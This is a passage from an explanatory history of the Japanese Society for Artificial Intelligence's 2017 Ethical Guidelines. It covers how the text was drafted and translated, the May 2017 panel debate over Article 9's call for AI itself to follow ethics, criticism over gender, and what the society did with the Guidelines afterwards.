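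If so, most of the restructuring was complete before the board softened the wording. The English version also lacks the grounds of discrimination, the clause on ill-fitting law, the ban on unauthorised access and the duty to repair harm, so those would have been cut by then too. In its Article 7, members "put in efforts" to prevent misuse, which suggests that the committee itself had begun to soften the duties. No document confirms any of this, and the translators may instead have reused phrases from an earlier English translation of the draft.

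Other differences look like translation problems. The English heading of Article 5 is "Security", but the Japanese word, *anzensei*, means safety, and the English text under the heading is also about safety. The English and Korean versions both turn Article 9's condition that AI must be able to follow the Guidelines into a requirement that it follow them.

The difference in the closing clause matters more. In the Japanese version, a committee meets when necessary to interpret or review the Guidelines, and the board must approve the outcome. In the English version, "the committee" gives the approval, so the same body appears to review the text and approve the result. The board had already rejected the text once, so its approval of later changes was not automatic.

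### How closely the result follows Tutiya's proposals

In his June 2016 slides on JSAI's website, Tutiya had divided the draft articles into citizens' duties and experts' duties. The new order fits this division. After the opening article on humanity, which Tutiya had put in neither group, Articles 2 to 4 contain all the citizens' duties and Articles 6 to 8 all the experts' duties. No merger combines duties from both groups. The order within each group is also nearly the same as in his slides.

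The mergers also deal with the overlaps he had complained about. The adopted text backs away from eliminating threats and repairing harm, which fits his advice not to declare things that cannot be done. But he had wanted the details in separate guidelines for action, and JSAI issued the Guidelines without these. In May 2017 someone was still asking the committee for a more concrete set of questions and answers.

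On one point, JSAI did the opposite of what he recommended. The Guidelines have no "meta clause" on compliance for people, and JSAI even removed the pledge from the preamble. Article 9 and the new article on safety do address what is special about AI, as he had suggested. But the only person on record as pushing for Article 9 is Nishida, who mentioned it at the 2017 session.

The order of the articles is a strong match, but no document shows that it came from Tutiya. The distinction between general and professional duties is an obvious one. Another commenter in 2016 had proposed treating fairness, respect for others and privacy as branches of obeying the law, which could also have produced the sequence of Articles 2 to 4. In his February statement, Matsuo did not credit Tutiya with any change. In comments collected before the May 2017 session, someone asked how the committee had decided the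 order of the articles, but JSAI's report records no answer.

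## What were the guidelines for, and what did critics find missing?

In his statement of 28 February 2017, Matsuo explained that the Ethics Committee wanted a continuous dialogue with the public about the good and bad effects of AI, and that the Guidelines were a preliminary policy for starting it. JSAI would begin by "expressing what is obvious", namely that it does research for the benefit of society. Matsuo hoped the public would recognise this and that the dialogue could build on it.

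On its Japanese page about the Guidelines, JSAI also explains that it wanted to state properly what AI researchers already take for granted. It hoped for discussion leading to the "sound" (*kenzen*) use of AI in society. Matsuo's English statement has "effective use" instead, which loses the moral sense of the Japanese word.

The word "obvious" fits the opening articles better than the later ones. Few researchers would deny that they should work for peace and human welfare. But an engineer who warns society about a danger in their own system could lose their job, and Matsuo himself called Article 9 unique.

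### Consensus before enforcement

Matsuo also wrote that the Guidelines were "not intended to come into practice immediately". JSAI had no pressing plan to check submitted manuscripts or research projects against them. If most of the public and most members wanted some practical process, the committee would review the text through further dialogue. At the open discussion that May, someone asked through an online form whether the Guidelines would restrict research. According to JSAI's English summary, the panellists said no and added that they wanted researchers to use the text to reflect on their own work.

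Critics usually object that rules without consequences change nothing. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* quotes Munn, who dismisses AI principles in general as "toothless", and finds no enforcement mechanism in the Japanese government's principles either. JSAI members face no penalty for ignoring the Guidelines, and conscientious members would probably have behaved well without them.

Matsuo answered that JSAI first hoped to reach a consensus, and this answer has some merit. The committee had found it hard to agree even on what AI is, and reworked the text after comments from the board. A reviewer checking manuscripts would also have had to decide whether an author had "striven" hard enough. Even without penalties, the text could help an engineer who wants to publish a warning and needs something to show a reluctant employer.

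But if the Guidelines only express what researchers find obvious, researchers already agree on the principles. They lacked agreement on how to apply them, and Matsuo proposed no survey, vote or date for finding out what the majority wanted. JSAI did invite comments after publication, but comments cannot show what most of the public thinks. JSAI also runs its own journal and conference, so it could have started by asking authors to name the potential dangers of their work. That would have put part of Article 7 into practice without punishing anyone. The need for consensus explains why the 2017 text was soft, but not why JSAI set out no plan for making it firmer.

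### May 2017: the comparison with foreign texts

The open discussion of 24 May 2017 took place at the annual conference in Nagoya and lasted 100 minutes. About half the audience came from outside JSAI. Ema and Nagakura moderated, and the other seven committee members sat on the panel with Yamakawa, Kurihara and a foreign guest, Danit Gal. Gal chaired the outreach committee of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

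Ema opened with a scheme adapted from neuroethics and set out in JSAI's detailed report. "Research ethics" covers the responsibilities and misconduct of researchers in any field. "AI ethics" covers AI's effects on society and the rules for developing it. "Ethical AI" means AI that itself behaves morally. She used the scheme to compare the Guidelines with other recent documents, including the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles.

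| Text | Published | Size | Main subject in Ema's scheme | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSAI Guidelines | February 2017 | Nine articles | Research ethics; Article 9 concerns ethical AI | No article |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | December 2016 | 138 pages on eight topics | AI ethics, with some ethical AI | Discussed |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | 23 principles | AI ethics, with some ethical AI | Discussed |

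The two foreign texts were also meant for funders, lawyers and others outside engineering. The JSAI Guidelines were mostly about how individual researchers should behave, and Gal considered such norms essential for developing ethical AI. She found the Guidelines unusual because they tell researchers to learn from society as well as communicate with it. JSAI added this when it revised the draft.

Shiono asked her whether the IEEE's text bound researchers. She replied, "in short no, but in a longer answer, yes", because the document directs attention to the main issues and the IEEE also writes technical standards. JSAI had no comparable standards to connect its general principles to engineering practice.

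Shiono also raised autonomous weapons as an urgent issue and asked how far engineers should join the debate. Gal said such weapons already existed and could be used for defence or attack. She thought engineers should keep possible misuse in mind, and pointed out that the Guidelines have an article on preventing it. She then asked the panel in return, "even if you could develop this kind of technology, should you?"

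In their answers, the panellists moved away from weapons. Some said that general-purpose AI implies autonomy, so handling the dangerous parts of autonomy was a problem for future research. Others wanted engineers to think about good uses. Another group objected that nobody can tell in advance what is good. They said researchers should therefore imagine the social effects as well as they can and would need some system for assessing misuse. JSAI's summary contains no proposal for a ban or a new article, although the committee had called for early international discussion of AI in warfare the year before.

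A later government council also left military AI out of the principles it published in 2019. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* cites a council member who said that the council had debated a principle against military AI, modelled on the clause of Japan's constitution that renounces war, but that most of the other members hesitated.

### What Article 9 asks

The Japanese heading of Article 9 means "request for AI to comply with ethics". The article requires AI to be able to follow the Guidelines as JSAI members do if it is to become a member of society or something similar. JSAI does not predict that AI will become a member, promise membership to an AI that complies, or specify who would decide. The article does not cover a translation program that remains a tool.

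Matsuo gave two different explanations of the scope. In February he wrote that the Guidelines are reflexive, meaning that they also apply to artefacts made in accordance with them. This would include ordinary software. In May he said the technology did not exist yet, but that "when we create high-level AI" it should abide by the Guidelines. Neither explanation relies on the condition about joining society, which is central to the article's wording.

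He compared the article to Asimov's laws, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The comparison works in that both set rules for the machine, but Asimov's laws place robots below humans, whereas Article 9 holds AI to the same rules as its makers and includes no duty to obey. Some of these rules, such as handling personal information properly, suit a machine well enough, but others do not. Article 8 asks members to strive to improve themselves, and some of the committee had worried in 2015 about machines that improve themselves.

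Matsuo expected the idea to appeal to the Japanese public because of Astro Boy, a robot boy, and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future. He wrote that such cartoons make it easy to imagine AI as a member of society. In May he also cited the myriad gods of Japanese tradition. This may explain why the committee thought the article would be popular, but a cartoon's popularity is not evidence that a machine can have duties. Scholars also disagree about the cultural claim. AI researchers often say that Japan distinguishes less sharply between people and machines than the West does, but *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* also cites work by Frumer and Gygi that disputes this.

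He also referred to the European debate on legal personhood for robots. Earlier that month the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause.

The committee had already discussed something similar in its September 2016 article in JSAI's journal, which considered who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. The members expected current law to work more or less unchanged at lower levels of automation. At Level 4, where the car drives itself under set conditions, they expected that manufacturers would sometimes be liable and insurance would have to change. They also imagined an "artificial person" (*jinkōjin*) alongside natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (such as companies). Artificial persons might come to compete on safety, much as companies compete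 for profit.

The idea of an artificial person is much less demanding than Article 9, which requires that the AI itself be able to follow an ethical code. A company can own property and pay damages without having a conscience, because its directors and staff make its decisions. An artificial person might likewise need only insurance and someone to answer for it. JSAI may have meant an artificial person when it wrote "something similar" to a member of society, but Matsuo did not make that connection in his statement.

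### Three readings and their problems

Gal's main objection applies to Article 9 if the article places a duty on machines, as its heading suggests. She said that people do not yet fully understand human intelligence, but they build AI in their own image and then expect it to behave and be accountable as humans are. It is odd to ask an AI to follow a rule if it cannot understand the rule or be held to account for breaking it.

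Matsuo's remark about artefacts suggests a design requirement that members build AI that can comply with the guidelines. This avoids Gal's objection, because the duty falls on people, and it fits Takeda's emphasis in 2015 on the designer's ethics. Under the Asilomar principles, developers should likewise design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour align with human values. But JSAI wrote Articles 1 to 8 for researchers, and a duty to "learn earnestly" from society is hard to turn into a specification. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* also argues that rules for advanced future AI conveniently do not impede research today. This is a good objection to a requirement limited to Matsuo's "high-level AI", but not to one that covered present systems.

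The Japanese wording best supports a third reading, as a condition for joining society. Taking this reading, Gal asked whether JSAI should also consider giving AI rights and obligations, since the Guidelines did not seem to deal with them. The panel was quite open to this, and one panellist thought the law needed to recognise AI as a person. When Gal asked about freedom of expression and autonomy without supervision, panellists replied that an AI partner would deserve freedom of expression, and that an AI member of society would have to communicate to fulfil its responsibilities. JSAI's summary includes no answer about unsupervised autonomy, the part of the question that matters most for safety.

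Matsuo told Gal that the article was there to prompt questions, such as what it means to be a member of society, and did not defend any one reading of it. It prompted such questions at least that evening, but it has had little influence as a rule to be followed. The communications ministry drew on JSAI's committee and several of the same experts for its own guidelines of 2017 and 2018, but left out the idea that AI itself should follow such guidelines.

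### The criticism over gender

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, published in the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, criticizes the Guidelines for not addressing sexism. It draws on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and on interviews conducted in 2021 with three experts who had helped write several sets of principles. The interviews it quotes concern government bodies, so its criticism of JSAI is based on documents, mainly the Guidelines and Matsuo's statement.

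The author argues that JSAI at first seemed to intend to prevent another cover dispute, but then published a text that mentions neither sexism nor gender discrimination. In the author's view, Matsuo's statement treats the problem as one of communication, because he assumes that the public misunderstands AI researchers and not that it may have good reason to criticise them. Scholars call this the "deficit model" because it attributes distrust of science to a lack of knowledge. The author also thinks that references to Asimov, Astro Boy and Doraemon draw attention to imaginary machines and away from current discrimination in the AI sector. The author calls the national pattern "ethics-washing", the use of ethical principles for show.

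Critics are right that the guidelines are silent on gender, and their point is stronger because JSAI removed the draft's list of grounds of discrimination, which included sex. Article 4's general ban on discrimination still protects women, but only in the development of AI. Neither version dealt with who gets to work in AI research or how the profession portrays women, so even the draft would not have covered a sexist magazine cover.

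The claim about JSAI's original intention is weaker, since the committee's minutes of February 2015 do not mention the cover.

The evidence on the deficit model is mixed. Matsuo wanted to reassure people that researchers are "not mad scientists". (The article attributes this remark to a committee member, but Matsuo was quoting Tutiya, the guest speaker of 2016.) But he also wrote of learning from the public "in earnest", and JSAI had removed the draft's language about enlightening the public. The criticism is most damaging given this aim of learning from the public. The public had given JSAI a very clear lesson in the cover dispute, yet three years later JSAI published a text about learning from society that contained nothing about it.

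JSAI later returned to the subject with a symposium on diversity and inclusion in the AI research community, reported in *【開催報告】シンポジウム「AI研究コミュニティのダイバーシティ＆インクルージョン」* (2021). Its undated code of conduct, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Anti-Harassment Policy*, lists the use of sexually offensive images in public spaces as an example of harassment. The policy applied to the June 2026 conference, according to JSAI's *2026年度 人工知能学会全国大会(第40回)* (2025). It says the board is to form a committee to consider a response each time a relevant issue arises, so JSAI was evidently able to attach a procedure to a rule.

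### What JSAI has done with the Guidelines since

JSAI does not appear to have revised the Guidelines. Its page about them links only to the Japanese text, the English version and the Korean translation, all of which it put online in 2017. The committee's notices on JSAI's website from August 2021 to June 2026 announce much other work but no new version. Nor does JSAI appear to have a system for checking papers.

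The committee has mostly held events, issued statements and given prizes. After a change of chair in 2018, JSAI held a conference session in 2019 called "Is there freedom in AI research?" and founded an award for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. It announced the result of the award's third round in May 2026. The committee held a symposium on AI and copyright in 2022. JSAI published a message about large generative models in April 2023 and issued recommendations for its fortieth anniversary in June 2026.

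A statement on machine learning and fairness probably comes closest to developing one of the articles. The committee issued it jointly with two machine learning groups from other Japanese societies, and JSAI announced it in December 2019 together with a symposium. Hiroshi Maruyama, a researcher at the AI company Preferred Networks, discussed it soon afterwards in an essay addressed to his colleagues. He wrote that one of the statement's main points was that treating fairness as a machine learning problem can make the concept clearer. In his example of hiring, an employer might count as fair for ignoring applicants' sex, or only if the share of women among those hired matches their share among the applicants. Under Article 4, developers should not discriminate, but the article does not help them choose between these two standards.

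Maruyama described the Guidelines as universal principles, then raised three things he considered more urgent. He wanted researchers to describe the technology accurately, to think harder about real threats such as the manipulation of people's decisions online, and to face the awkward questions that AI raises about human values. The first two are close to Articles 6 and 7. He seems to have agreed with the Guidelines but found them too general for the problems of 2019.

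The Guidelines are not prominent at JSAI today. The contents list of JSAI's English outline page includes the anti-harassment policy but not the Guidelines, and the president, Yoichi Motomura, does not mention them in an anniversary address that stresses diversity and inclusivity. Interest in the ethics of machines themselves has continued separately. In 2025 Yamakawa, who had sat on the 2017 panel, joined a JSAI study group's discussion of "The Need to Study Emergent Machine Ethics Now", published in *SIG-AGI 30th Panel Discussion* (Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues, 2025).
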